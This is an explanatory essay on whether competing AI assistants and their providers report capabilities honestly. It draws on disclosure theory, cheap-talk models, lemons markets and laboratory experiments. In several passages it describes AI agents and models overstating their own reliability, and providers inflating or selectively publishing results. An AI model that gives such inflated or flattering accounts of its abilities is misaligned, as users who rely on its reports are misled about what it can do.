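# Do competing AI assistants report their own capabilities honestly or inflate them?

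## Why competition might force honest claims, and when it cannot

A person who wants a contract summarized or a program debugged can choose among many AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks described in ordinary language. She would like to know how often an assistant gets such tasks right, but she usually cannot observe this. She has to decide how far to rely on a capability self-report, which is a statement by the assistant, or by its provider on its behalf, of how well it can do the task. She is the receiver of this report, and whoever makes it is the sender. The sender gains if she delegates the task to that assistant and loses if she picks a rival or does the work herself.

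Long before AI assistants existed, economists studied how honestly sellers describe what they sell, using examples such as used cars, diamonds and salesmen. They found that sellers may end up revealing almost everything, including facts that hurt them, if buyers can check their claims. Otherwise, the claims can become worthless and good sellers may leave the market. Which outcome fits AI assistants depends partly on who makes the claim.

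### Who makes the claim

Sometimes the model itself makes the claim, as when a user asks it, "Can you do this reliably?" Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, discusses this for AI agents, which are assistants that use tools and pass work to one another. He calls asking the agent the natural first reaction and gives two reasons why it fails. Language models are poorly calibrated about their own competence, meaning their stated confidence does not match how often they succeed. In an open network, every provider also has an incentive to describe itself generously. The calibration problem would remain even if nobody stood to gain from the answer.

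An agent's published description is another source of information about what it can do. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a convention that lets agents call each other, an agent publishes a "card" listing its skills. Under the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, each tool has a name, a description and a specification of its inputs and outputs. As Mittal points out, these formats describe how to invoke a skill. They have no field for how often the result is correct, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires. A skill is either listed or not, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one publish the same entry.

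He illustrates the consequence with a planning agent that asks another agent to summarize a contract's indemnification clauses. That agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model and returns a clean summary that mixes up which party indemnifies the other. No error message appears, and the planner puts the summary into the final document. Errors also compound when agents work in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

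The company that sells the assistant also makes claims about it, usually by publishing scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. An outsider with access to the model and the tasks can in principle repeat the method behind a score, but the company still chooses which scores to publish.

### Five assistants and the price of silence

Suppose five providers each sell one assistant, and the assistants succeed at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of a user's tasks. Each provider knows its own rate. Users know the five rates but not which assistant has which rate. A provider may publish its rate or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false one, because users can check. Every provider wants users to think as highly of its assistant as possible.

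If all five providers stay silent, users expect the average rate, 60%, from each assistant. That undervalues the two best assistants, so their providers publish. Users now know that each remaining assistant has a rate of 20, 40 or 60%, and they expect 40%. The provider of the 60% assistant then does better by publishing, which lowers the expectation again.

| Rates still undisclosed | What users expect of a silent assistant | Who publishes next |
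|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100% | 60% | the 80% and 100% providers |
| 20, 40, 60% | 40% | the 60% provider |
| 20, 40% | 30% | the 40% provider |
| 20% | 20% | nobody |

Economists call this process unraveling. The 40% provider voluntarily publishes an unflattering number because users would otherwise assume something worse. Only the worst provider stays silent, and users can still work out its rate because it is the only one missing.

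Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, described the process for labor markets, where certification "unravels from the top down". Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, developed the argument for company takeovers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalized it to sellers of goods. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for what he called a persuasion game, in which a salesman may report or conceal data about his product but may not misreport them.

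The rounds in the table illustrate the result, but Milgrom's proof doesn't need them. Any provider can get users to rate its assistant at its true rate by publishing that rate, so it will do something else only if users then rate the assistant at least as highly. No estimate can therefore be below the true rate. Users who reason correctly are also right on average, so their five estimates must average 60%, as the true rates do. Since no estimate is too low and the averages match, every estimate must equal the true rate.

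Vague claims do not help a seller hide low quality. Grossman's example is a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. A user who reasons like this reads "solves at least 60% of tasks" as exactly 60%.

In Grossman's model, competition is enough to make sellers disclose their quality, but it isn't necessary. With free entry, a good seller whom buyers lump together with bad ones will disclose and collect a higher price, which Grossman calls "reasonably obvious". He finds it remarkable that a monopolist discloses too, even one whose customers have never bought from it before and never will again. Sellers in the model disclose because buyers assume the worst about anything left out and can check whatever is included. Rivals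 can make it easier for buyers to learn to assume the worst, since a missing score is more noticeable next to four published ones.

### What the argument takes for granted

Sellers in real markets often disclose less than this. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, begins its list of theoretical questions with why sellers do not voluntarily disclose through unraveling. The usual answers start from the argument's assumptions, of which there are at least five.

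Competition can force honest claims only if the claims can be checked. Grossman gives the example of a diamond seller who states the stone's weight and lets the buyer return it if an objective party finds that it weighs less. He contrasts this with a doctor who declares himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify that, mainly because "best" is too vague. The doctor could be more exact about his contribution to the study of ulcers, but the patient might need four years of medical school to follow the explanation. Claims about AI can be of either kind. "Excellent at legal reasoning" resembles the doctor's boast, while a stated number of correct answers on a named and available test is closer to the diamond's weight.

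Disclosure has to be free or cheap for competition to force it. Suppose that proving its rate costs a provider the equivalent of 5 percentage points in users' esteem. The 40% provider nets 35 by publishing, which still beats the 30 it would get by staying silent with the 20% provider, so the unraveling proceeds as before. At a cost of 15 points, it nets 25. If users expect 30% from a silent assistant, it stays silent, and users can't tell the two worst assistants apart. If users already treat silence as a sign of 20%, it publishes, because 25 beats 20. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on how suspicious users are to begin with. At a cost of 25 points, the provider nets 15, less than the 20 that even the most suspicious users would grant it for staying silent, so it never publishes.

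*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states the general rule for company managers deciding whether to reveal information to investors. Full disclosure is possible only if no manager's value, net of the disclosure cost, falls below the value investors would assign to the worst news. Whether a cost is small enough therefore depends on how far apart the senders are. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives a case in which any positive cost prevents full disclosure. Its senders can pay to certify how fresh their information is, but as information gets older, each further step in age reduces its value by less, so only those with fresh information certify. By the same logic, many mediocre assistants a point or two apart could stay silent at a cost that would not deter five assistants spaced 20 points apart.

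Users must also know that the provider has the evidence. If a provider might never have tested its assistant, users cannot tell whether it is hiding results or has none. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* traces this problem to work by Ronald Dye in 1985. Milgrom acknowledged that his own model makes a strong assumption here, in effect that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

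The receivers also have to be skeptical. The buyer in Milgrom's model adopts what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism and suspects that anything the seller withholds is unfavorable. If receivers are naive and give a silent seller the benefit of the doubt, the seller can keep unfavorable information hidden.

The last assumption is that all receivers rank quality in the same order, so that everyone agrees which news is bad. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, studied products with several attributes that customers weigh differently. They showed that for some patterns of preference, a firm may withhold information about its quality even when disclosure costs nothing, and that this can happen with both good and poor products. Assistants are products of this kind. A hospital might like an assistant that declines a third of its tasks because it is unsure of them, while a marketing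 department might hate it. If the provider omits that figure, users therefore have no single worst case to assume.

### When nobody can check

If users cannot check what the same five providers say, the providers' claims become what economists call cheap talk, meaning that making a claim involves no expense or penalty and nobody can verify it. If users gave any extra credit to an assistant described as 100% reliable, the provider of the 20% assistant would describe it that way as readily as the provider of the perfect one. All five therefore claim 100%. Users who understand this learn nothing from the claim and go back to expecting 60% from every assistant.

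If users put more trust in a more modest claim, such as 80%, because it sounded more honest, every provider would claim 80%. No two messages can produce different levels of trust for long, because every provider would switch to the more trusted one. Economists call this result pooling, meaning that senders of different quality say the same thing.

Cheap talk can sometimes convey information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the two want somewhat different actions. It shows that the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests, the more informative the message can be.

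The standard worked example applies to assistants as follows. The true success rate t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a level of reliance a. Her loss is (a − t)², so she wants her reliance to match the true rate. The sender's loss is (a − t − b)², so the sender wants her reliance to exceed the true rate by b, the sender's bias. She can't trust exact reports, because if she did, a sender with a rate of 0.60 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.65. With that bias, the most informative equilibrium has three messages, which cover rates from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1.

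The ranges have to widen toward the top. When the user hears the lowest message, she sets her reliance on the assistant at the middle of that message's range, about 0.07. When she hears the next one, she sets it at 0.30. An assistant whose true rate is 0.13 wants 0.18, which is halfway between these, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Each range is 4b wider than the one below it. Once b reaches 0.25, there is only one range, and the message carries no information.

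Providers competing for a task have less reason to be honest than any of these senders. The sender in the worked example wants only a little more reliance than its quality deserves, so one with a poor assistant does not want to pass for the best. A provider that earns a fee for every task it wins wants as much reliance as possible, whatever its true success rate. If the provider also loses something when it fails, for instance through refunds, its interests partly align with the user's again, and a rough message might be worth listening to.

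Adding more rivals does not fix this, because ten providers will all claim 100%. Competition can even put honest providers at a greater disadvantage, since one that admits to 60% next to nine claims of 100% loses the job whenever the user takes those claims literally. A rival with both the knowledge and the means to expose a false claim would help, but that again depends on claims being checked.

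Formal work on cheap talk with several senders lends some support to this pessimism. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, compares one expert who holds all the information with several experts who each hold a piece of it. In their example, a city manager will build a solar plant only if it is at least 75% likely to be cost effective, while the experts think 50% is enough. Each expert knows that her vote matters only when the other votes are favorable enough that one more yes would persuade the manager to build. In that case she already wants the plant, whatever her own evidence suggests, so she always votes yes. Every expert reasons this way, so the manager learns nothing from the votes. A single expert holding all the evidence could have conveyed some of it, provided the evidence was good enough.

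These experts share a goal, so the result does not describe a market of competing assistants. It does show that having many senders does not guarantee an informed receiver. Feddersen and Gradwohl also mention a known exception, from Marco Battaglini, in which senders with different preferences reveal everything to one receiver. It requires each sender to be perfectly informed about a situation with several dimensions. For assistants, each provider would have to know its competitors' success rates as well as its own.

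### What happens to the good sellers

If users expect 60% from every assistant, they overvalue those that do worse and undervalue those that do better. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows where this can lead, using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Owners know how good their cars are but buyers don't, so all cars sell at one price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality on offer then falls, buyers lower what they will pay, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

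In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold. Quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale would benefit both sides. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars worth p or less to them. The average quality of those cars is p/2, which makes them worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price. Akerlof concluded that the harm from dishonesty includes both the cheated buyer's loss and the honest business that never takes place.

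The same thing can happen to the five assistants if better ones cost more to run and a provider stays in business only when users rate its assistant at or above its true level. If users expect 60%, the 80% and 100% providers withdraw. The remaining assistants average 40%, so the 60% provider withdraws too. The average then falls to 30% and the 40% provider leaves, so only the worst remains. These are the same numbers, in the same order, as in the unraveling table. Viscusi connected the two processes by treating certification as an alternative to exit. In his account, a seller of above-average quality who faces a price based on the average will prove its quality if it can and leave if it cannot.

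Mittal argues that open networks of AI agents already have the structure of a lemons market. Unlike a used car's quality, an agent's quality depends on its provider's continued spending on computing power, careful engineering and evaluation. A provider that spends on reliability publishes the same skill listing as one that doesn't and earns no more trust, so it makes sense to stop spending. He concludes that a protocol that accepts advertised skills without checking them has only one stable outcome, which is bad.

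Mittal presents this as a theoretical argument, without new measurements. It is probably too strong for markets where customers come back. Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licensing, and brand names, the last of which let a disappointed buyer retaliate by not buying again. People who use an assistant every day learn something about it, but that knowledge goes out of date if the provider replaces the underlying model without changing the description. Mittal notes that nothing in the current protocols would reveal the change.

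### Leaving out the truth and stating a falsehood

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier research into games where senders can withhold information but cannot lie, and cheap-talk games, where they can lie without penalty. Games with penalties for lying fall between the two.

Grossman's diamond example separates withholding from lying. A seller whose diamond weighs one ounce tells the truth if he says it weighs at least half an ounce, and lies if he says it weighs two. For an assistant that succeeds 60% of the time, publishing nothing is withholding, and advertising a 90% success rate is inflation. Publishing only the flattering test results is also withholding, as long as each result is genuine. Milgrom analyzed a version of this in which the buyer can take in only some of the data. If a salesman has ten results and the buyer can take in three, there is an equilibrium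 in which he reports the best three and she assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. She is not fooled, but she does not learn how bad the other seven are.

Withholding information and lying also call for different remedies. Grossman distinguished laws that compel disclosure from laws that forbid lying. In his model, compelling disclosure adds nothing when checking is free and lies are ruled out, because buyers' skepticism already pushes sellers to disclose. Skepticism is less useful against false statements. A user who equally distrusts every claim of 100% won't be misled by the 20% assistant, but she will also pass over the one that really is perfect.

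Both theories also assume that the sender knows the truth. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A company that has run a test is like that seller, but a language model asked about its own ability may not be. Mittal describes confidently wrong answers from agents as "faithful reports of mistaken beliefs". A model can overstate its ability without concealing anything, and in that case neither suspicion nor a penalty for lying will reveal the true rate, so somebody has to measure it.

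## How people read what sellers leave out: laboratory disclosure games and a simulated AI market

Unraveling works only if users treat a missing success rate as bad news, and ordinary markets give some reason to doubt that they do. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) note in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades unless they had to, many universities publicized only the rankings in which they did well, and many grocery products carried no nutritional information until it became mandatory. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that film studios sometimes withhold their weaker films from critics until they open, and that audiences do not fully infer that a withheld film is weak.

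Examples like these have many possible explanations. A restaurant may not post its grade because posting it is a nuisance, or because customers already know the place. Jin and colleagues therefore studied the question in a laboratory, where they could make disclosure free and lying impossible. The published article, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), reports the same main findings as the working paper. The detailed figures come from the working paper's May 2018 revision.

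### Guessing a secret number

In each round of the game, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender either reported the number or skipped. Reports were always true because the software filled in the number. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half.

If the secret number was b and the guess was a, the receiver earned 110 − 20 × |b − a|^1.4 points, so an exact guess earned the most. The sender earned 110 − 20 × |5 − a|^1.4 points, whatever the secret number was. A guess of 5 gave the sender 110 points, a guess of 3 gave 57, a guess of 2 gave 17, and a guess of 1 gave −29. Participants saw these amounts in a table, so they didn't need to use the formulas. If everyone reasons as disclosure theory assumes, senders report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers guess 1 when the sender reports nothing.

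The main sessions had 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, who each played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. One group of 114 kept the same role throughout and never learned the outcome of a round. Another 120 switched roles at random, also without learning the outcomes. The remaining 90 switched roles and learned after every round what the secret number was, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed and their own earnings.

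| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind a silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

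Senders nearly always reported high numbers, as the theory predicts, but without feedback they hid a 2 more often than they reported it. This was sensible because receivers guessed about 2.25 on average when the sender stayed silent, which is better for the sender than a guess of 2 and worse than a guess of 3.

Without feedback, the receivers made the mistake of guessing about half a point too high when a sender stayed silent. The most profitable guess against these senders was 1.5. A guess of 1 would have been too low, because the senders were hiding many 2s and some 3s.

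After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what they thought the other side had done. In the groups without feedback, senders estimated receivers' average guess after a silence at 2.27 and 2.14, close to the truth. Receivers in those groups believed that senders with a 2 reported it about 27% of the time, but the actual rate was 42 or 43%. Receivers also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. Receivers who think that senders often hide middling numbers have less reason to take silence as a sign of a low one.

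The people who switched roles were thus shrewd about silence when they were senders but too trusting of it when they were receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that receiving may be harder because it requires working out what the sender would have done with each number. When participants with fixed roles made one more guess for ten times the pay, receivers still fell about as far short of the best possible earnings as before. In separate sessions with secret numbers from 1 to 10, receivers again guessed too high after a silence.

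Individual receivers differed widely, which these averages don't show. Jin and colleagues estimated how much each receiver's guesses reflected correct beliefs about silence and how much they reflected the naive belief that all five numbers were still equally likely. Most receivers were close to one extreme or the other.

Feedback after every round made receivers' guesses much more accurate, though it took time. In the first 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 2.19 on average when the sender stayed silent, while the true average was 1.90. In the last 15 rounds they guessed 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. Senders responded by reporting more of their 2s. Without feedback, receivers were still guessing about half a point too high at the end. After round 45, the participants who had switched roles saw a summary of how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number,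 but neither the reports nor the guesses changed significantly in the next five rounds.

The kind of feedback that worked is rare outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues point out that a buyer discovers at once how crunchy a cereal is, but not how much fat a salad dressing contains. Users of AI assistants are somewhere in between, because they may notice when an assistant gets a task wrong but seldom find out which test results its provider withheld.

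### What naive users do to the five assistants

We can work out how such users affect a market using the five assistants with success rates of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Suppose half of all users are naive and always assume that a silent provider's assistant has the average success rate, 60%. The other half reason correctly about which providers are silent.

The 80% and 100% providers publish, as they would if everyone were skeptical. With three assistants still undisclosed, skeptical users expect 40% from a silent one and naive users expect 60%, so staying silent is worth 50 on average. The 60% provider would get 60 by publishing, so it publishes too. Skeptical users then expect 30% from a silent assistant while naive users still expect 60%, so silence is worth 45. The 40% provider would get only 40 by publishing, so it stays silent, and the unraveling stops with two assistants undisclosed.

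This is close to what happened in the laboratory. If each step in the secret number stands for 20 points, the average guess of 2.25 after a silence corresponds to 45%. The highest number that senders without feedback usually hid was 2, or 40%.

More generally, if a share n of users is naive and the two worst assistants' providers stay silent, silence is worth 30 + 30n. Once more than a third of users are naive, this exceeds the 40 that the 40% provider would get by publishing. If skeptical users instead assume that only the 20% assistant is silent, silence is worth 20 + 40n, and the 40% provider has no reason to stop publishing until more than half of users are naive. When the naive share is between a third and a half, the 40% provider can either keep publishing or stay silent, depending on what skeptical users assume. The 60% provider publishes as long as any users are skeptical, so this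 kind of naivety lets only providers of below-average quality benefit from silence.

It also harms skeptical users. While naive users overrate the 20% assistant by 40 points and the 40% assistant by 20, skeptical users know that a silent assistant is one of these two but can't tell which, so they rate both at 30%. If all users had been skeptical, the 40% provider would have published, and they could have told the two apart.

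### Adding a rival

A rival might help because senders who fear losing the receiver may disclose more, and because receivers may become more suspicious of a blank when they see it next to a published number. Sheth (2021), *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested both ideas with the secret-number game. The earlier discussion paper, Sheth (2019), gives the details.

In the experiment, 173 participants at the University of Nottingham played 30 rounds in fixed roles without feedback. In the baseline, one sender faced one receiver. In the competition treatment, two senders each got their own secret number and decided separately whether to report it. The receiver guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender. The computer then picked which sender counted for payment, with a 75% chance of picking the preferred one. The other sender earned nothing.

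| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 7% | 9% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 91% | 98% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 98% |
| Average number behind a silence | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after a silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Competition made senders report 2s, 3s and 4s significantly more often, although they still hid most of their 2s. Receivers' guesses after a silence hardly changed, even though the hidden numbers were now lower, so the average overestimate grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Receivers guessed no lower for a silent sender when the other sender had reported a number than when both were silent.

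Receivers still earned more under competition. They lost more each time a sender stayed silent, but senders stayed silent less often, and receivers could easily guess exactly when a number was reported. They could also avoid silent senders. When Sheth excluded this last advantage, the gain in earnings was only marginally significant.

The experiment's design may overstate how much competition encourages weak providers to disclose. Receivers earned points for accurate guesses and gained nothing from a high number itself, so they had good reason to prefer any sender who reported to one who didn't. When one sender reported a 2 and the other was silent, they chose the 2 about 95% of the time. Someone choosing an AI assistant cares more about getting a high success rate than about having an accurate estimate of a low one. If she assumes a silent provider has a 45% success rate, she will pass over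 one that admits to 40%, and that provider gains nothing by disclosing.

Sheth also cites contrary field evidence from a study by Ginger Zhe Jin, which found that American health plans in relatively competitive areas became less likely over time to disclose quality data through a national accreditation body. Sheth guesses that these plans had local reputations and could compete on other things, such as price. The senders in the experiment had no reputation and nothing else to compete on.

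Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, agree with Sheth that competition increases disclosure, but they found that buyers in their experiment did not benefit. In Sheth's description of an earlier version of the study, sellers chose which evidence about a product to disclose, and buyers then bid for the product. Buyers allowed for some, but not all, of this selection. They became more naive when sellers competed, which canceled the benefit of the additional disclosure.

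According to Penczynski and colleagues, describing a situation as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take less care because they feel protected. Buyers seemed to regard competition as making them safer, and so were less careful. If this carries over to AI assistants, a provider could gain by stressing how competitive its market is, whether or not that is true.

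The two experiments differ mainly in whether the receiver can take a disclosure at face value. In Sheth's game, a reported number is the whole truth and the receiver only has to copy it, so each additional report removes a possible error. In the bidding experiment, the seller picks what to show, so the buyer has to discount even what she sees, and more disclosure gives a careless buyer more to misjudge. Users of AI assistants would be in a position like that of Sheth's receivers if every provider took the same single test, but they are closer to the bidders if providers choose among many benchmark results.

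Across the experiments, competition changed how sellers behaved but did not make buyers more skeptical. Rival sellers can therefore reveal more facts, but they do not seem to correct what people believe about the facts that stay hidden.

### Several facts, and a choice of which to show

Assistants have several qualities that matter, such as accuracy, speed and how often they invent sources. In theory, this can leave users with less information, because a provider has more ways to disclose only part of what it knows. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, expected the opposite from real people. They reasoned that receivers should become suspicious when a sender reports only one of two attributes, because the omission looks deliberate.

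One experiment compared the usual game with a version in which the sender had two secret numbers and could report both, one or neither. The receiver guessed each number separately. With two numbers, senders reported 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time, up from 16.5% with a single number. Overall disclosure rose from 57.2% to 65%. But receivers were no more suspicious of silence than in the usual game. In both versions, they responded as if silence carried no information, guessing close to 3, the average of the five possible numbers.

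Farina and Leccese also asked senders and receivers about their beliefs. Senders with two numbers disclosed more because they expected receivers to judge a withheld number more harshly, particularly when the other number was visible. Receivers did not judge it more harshly, so the senders disclosed more because of a mistaken belief. Companies that measure how customers respond to their advertising might discover the same mistake and go back to hiding their weak points.

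In all these number games, players can hide something only by staying silent. A provider that has run many tests can also fill the available space with its best results, as the salesman does in Milgrom's theory. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied how real people handle this kind of selection in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University.

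The sender in this experiment knew whether an urn was red or yellow, each equally likely, and wanted the receiver to think it was red. The urn held balls with letters on them. In a red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in a yellow urn these shares were reversed. Bs were slightly more common in red urns and Cs in yellow ones. The sender saw some balls from the urn and could show the receiver either one or up to three, depending on the treatment. The number of balls the sender saw also varied, and was either the number they could show, 10, or 50. Receivers always knew how many balls the sender had seen, and they stated how likely they thought it was that the urn was red.

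How much the receiver can learn from a ball depends on how many balls the sender has drawn. If the sender has drawn a single ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the sender has drawn 50 balls, even a yellow urn will almost certainly have produced an A. If every sender then shows the best ball available, the receiver learns almost nothing from an A, and the chance of a red urn stays at about 50%.

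Receivers partly understood this. Those who saw an A put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when it was the sender's only ball, and at 64% when the sender had picked it from 50. A few senders declined to show misleading balls, so an A picked from 50 was slightly stronger evidence of a red urn than the theory implies. Even allowing for this, receivers in that treatment were about 10 points too optimistic on average.

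When senders could show every ball they had, they held back about a third of them. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they used 95 to 100% of the space available and relied on selection. Receivers made errors of similar size in both situations, overestimating the chance of a red urn by 10 to 15 percentage points when the sender showed nothing and by 5 to 12 points when they saw a full set of selected balls. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common.

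A larger pool could make communication much worse. Farina and colleagues measured communication by the correlation between the urn's true color and the receiver's stated belief, where 1 would be perfect. When senders could show three balls, the correlation was 0.59 if they had drawn three, 0.62 if they had drawn 10, and 0.15 if they had drawn 50. These figures come from the second half of the sessions, and participants got full feedback after every round. The problem may have persisted despite this experience because the evidence was noisy and a naive guess often turned out well.

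Requiring senders to fill the space would change little when the pool is large, since they already fill it. Requiring them to show a larger share of what they have may help more. With a pool of 10, letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62, but the same change made no significant difference with a pool of 50.

Some senders were unwilling to mislead. When the urn was yellow, they held back their good balls and often showed bad ones, a behavior Farina and colleagues call deception aversion. In the treatment with three balls from a pool of 50, these senders made up 17% of all senders and earned about 51 points a round, while those who simply showed their best balls earned about 65. Some people are therefore honest even when there is no penalty for misleading others, but they earn less, and a company with the same scruples would have to compete with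 rivals that lack them.

### Ten AI systems to choose from

None of the experiments above involved AI. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people recruited online used a simulated market of AI systems. Each participant made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents.

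Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score of about 65% or 90% for each system. All good systems had the high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, which had done well on a test and failed on the actual task. Another 30 people, who chose from nine poor systems and one good one, saw both the score and a rating of the data behind each system, which together identified the good one with certainty.

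Erlei and colleagues expected, based on earlier studies, that people would get about 55% of the answers right on their own, so whether to delegate depended on how many systems were poor and what a participant could see. The success rates in the table follow from the design. The delegation rates combine participants with and without accuracy scores and are calculated from the counts in the study's regression tables.

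| Poor systems among the ten | Success rate of a random choice | Success rate of a choice among high scorers | Decisions participants delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

With three poor systems, a typical participant should have delegated every time, and with nine she should never have delegated unless she could identify the good one. Participants did delegate less when there were more poor systems, but the change was much smaller than it should have been. They also learned little over the 30 rounds, although they found out after each decision whether the answer was right. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. In the secret-number game, feedback revealed exactly what the sender had hidden, but here a wrong answer could also come from a good system.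 The pool also changed after every decision, so nobody could stick with a system that had worked.

The accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but they did affect which systems people chose. Without scores, participants picked poor systems about as often as if they were choosing at random. With scores, they picked them significantly less often in all three markets, which had three, six and nine poor systems, and the effect was strongest in the market with three. The scores gained participants about 1.2 right answers per ten decisions with three poor systems and 0.8 with six. With nine, the gain was about 0.3 and not statistically significant. Most of the high-scoring systems in that market were poor, so even someone who read the scores carefully would usually have picked a poor one.

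Erlei and colleagues say this partial disclosure helped enough to almost offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but their regression shows a smaller benefit. Without scores, going from three poor systems to six cost participants about 39 coins per ten decisions, and the scores offset about 25 of those. That is still a substantial gain from incomplete and sometimes misleading information.

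The participants who could identify the good system almost always avoided the poor ones, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had delegated everything, the equivalent of about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but the experiment did not test them. Even if a provider proves that its assistant is excellent, users may rely on it less than the evidence warrants.

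The good system would still have gained a lot from disclosure. In the market with nine poor systems, participants without full information delegated about a third of their decisions, and those who saw only names chose roughly at random, so the good system would have received roughly 3% of all decisions. With full disclosure it received well over half, so a real provider in that position would have a strong reason to publish.

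No provider in this market could do so, however, because the experimenters decided what participants saw. Participants could therefore infer nothing about a system from a missing score. The scores were also genuine, prices were fixed, and the share of poor systems stayed the same whatever people chose. The poor systems were unusually bad, answering only 15% of yes-or-no questions correctly, when a coin toss would get half right. The experiment measures what people do with information once they have it, not whether competing providers would supply it. That depends partly on what providers know about their own systems and each other's.

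## When a rival may have nothing to disclose: models of several competing senders

In the secret-number game, every receiver knew that each sender had a number to report. But the provider of an AI assistant may have no number for the task a user cares about. It may have tested the assistant on programming problems and school exams but never on indemnification clauses. If it publishes no success rate for contract work, it may not have measured one.

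Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move a company's share price without changing its future earnings. Later research took up the explanation that investors don't know whether the manager has the information. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, points out that sellers who have no information cannot credibly say so. For example, a provider that has not tested its model can hardly prove that no test took place.

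### How much a provider can hide

Suppose an assistant's success rate t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its provider has a test result with probability p. The provider publishes the result if it is at or above some cutoff s and otherwise stays silent. Silent providers then come in two kinds. Those without a result make up a share 1 − p of all providers, and their average success rate is 1/2. Those hiding a result make up a share ps, and their average is s/2. A user who reasons correctly therefore expects a silent assistant to have a success rate of

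[(1 − p)/2 + ps²/2] / [(1 − p) + ps].

A provider whose result is exactly s must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this expression has to equal s. Rearranging gives

ps²/2 + (1 − p)s − (1 − p)/2 = 0,

and the solution is s = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a provider has a result | Cutoff | Providers that stay silent | Silent providers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
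| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

In the first row, users rate every silent assistant at 41%. That is 9 points too low for the average untested assistant and 31 points too high for one that scored 10% in a test its provider did not disclose. Providers can hide low results here even though users' ratings are correct on average, whereas senders in the laboratory could hide low numbers because receivers guessed too high.

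In the last row, only 1% of providers lack a result but 10% stay silent, so nine in ten silent providers are withholding a result. The assistants of those withholding are all very poor, with success rates below 9%. Silence is therefore a much stronger sign of a poor assistant when nearly every provider runs the test than when the task is unusual. Users with specialized work, who most need a relevant number, have the least reason to be suspicious when they can't find one.

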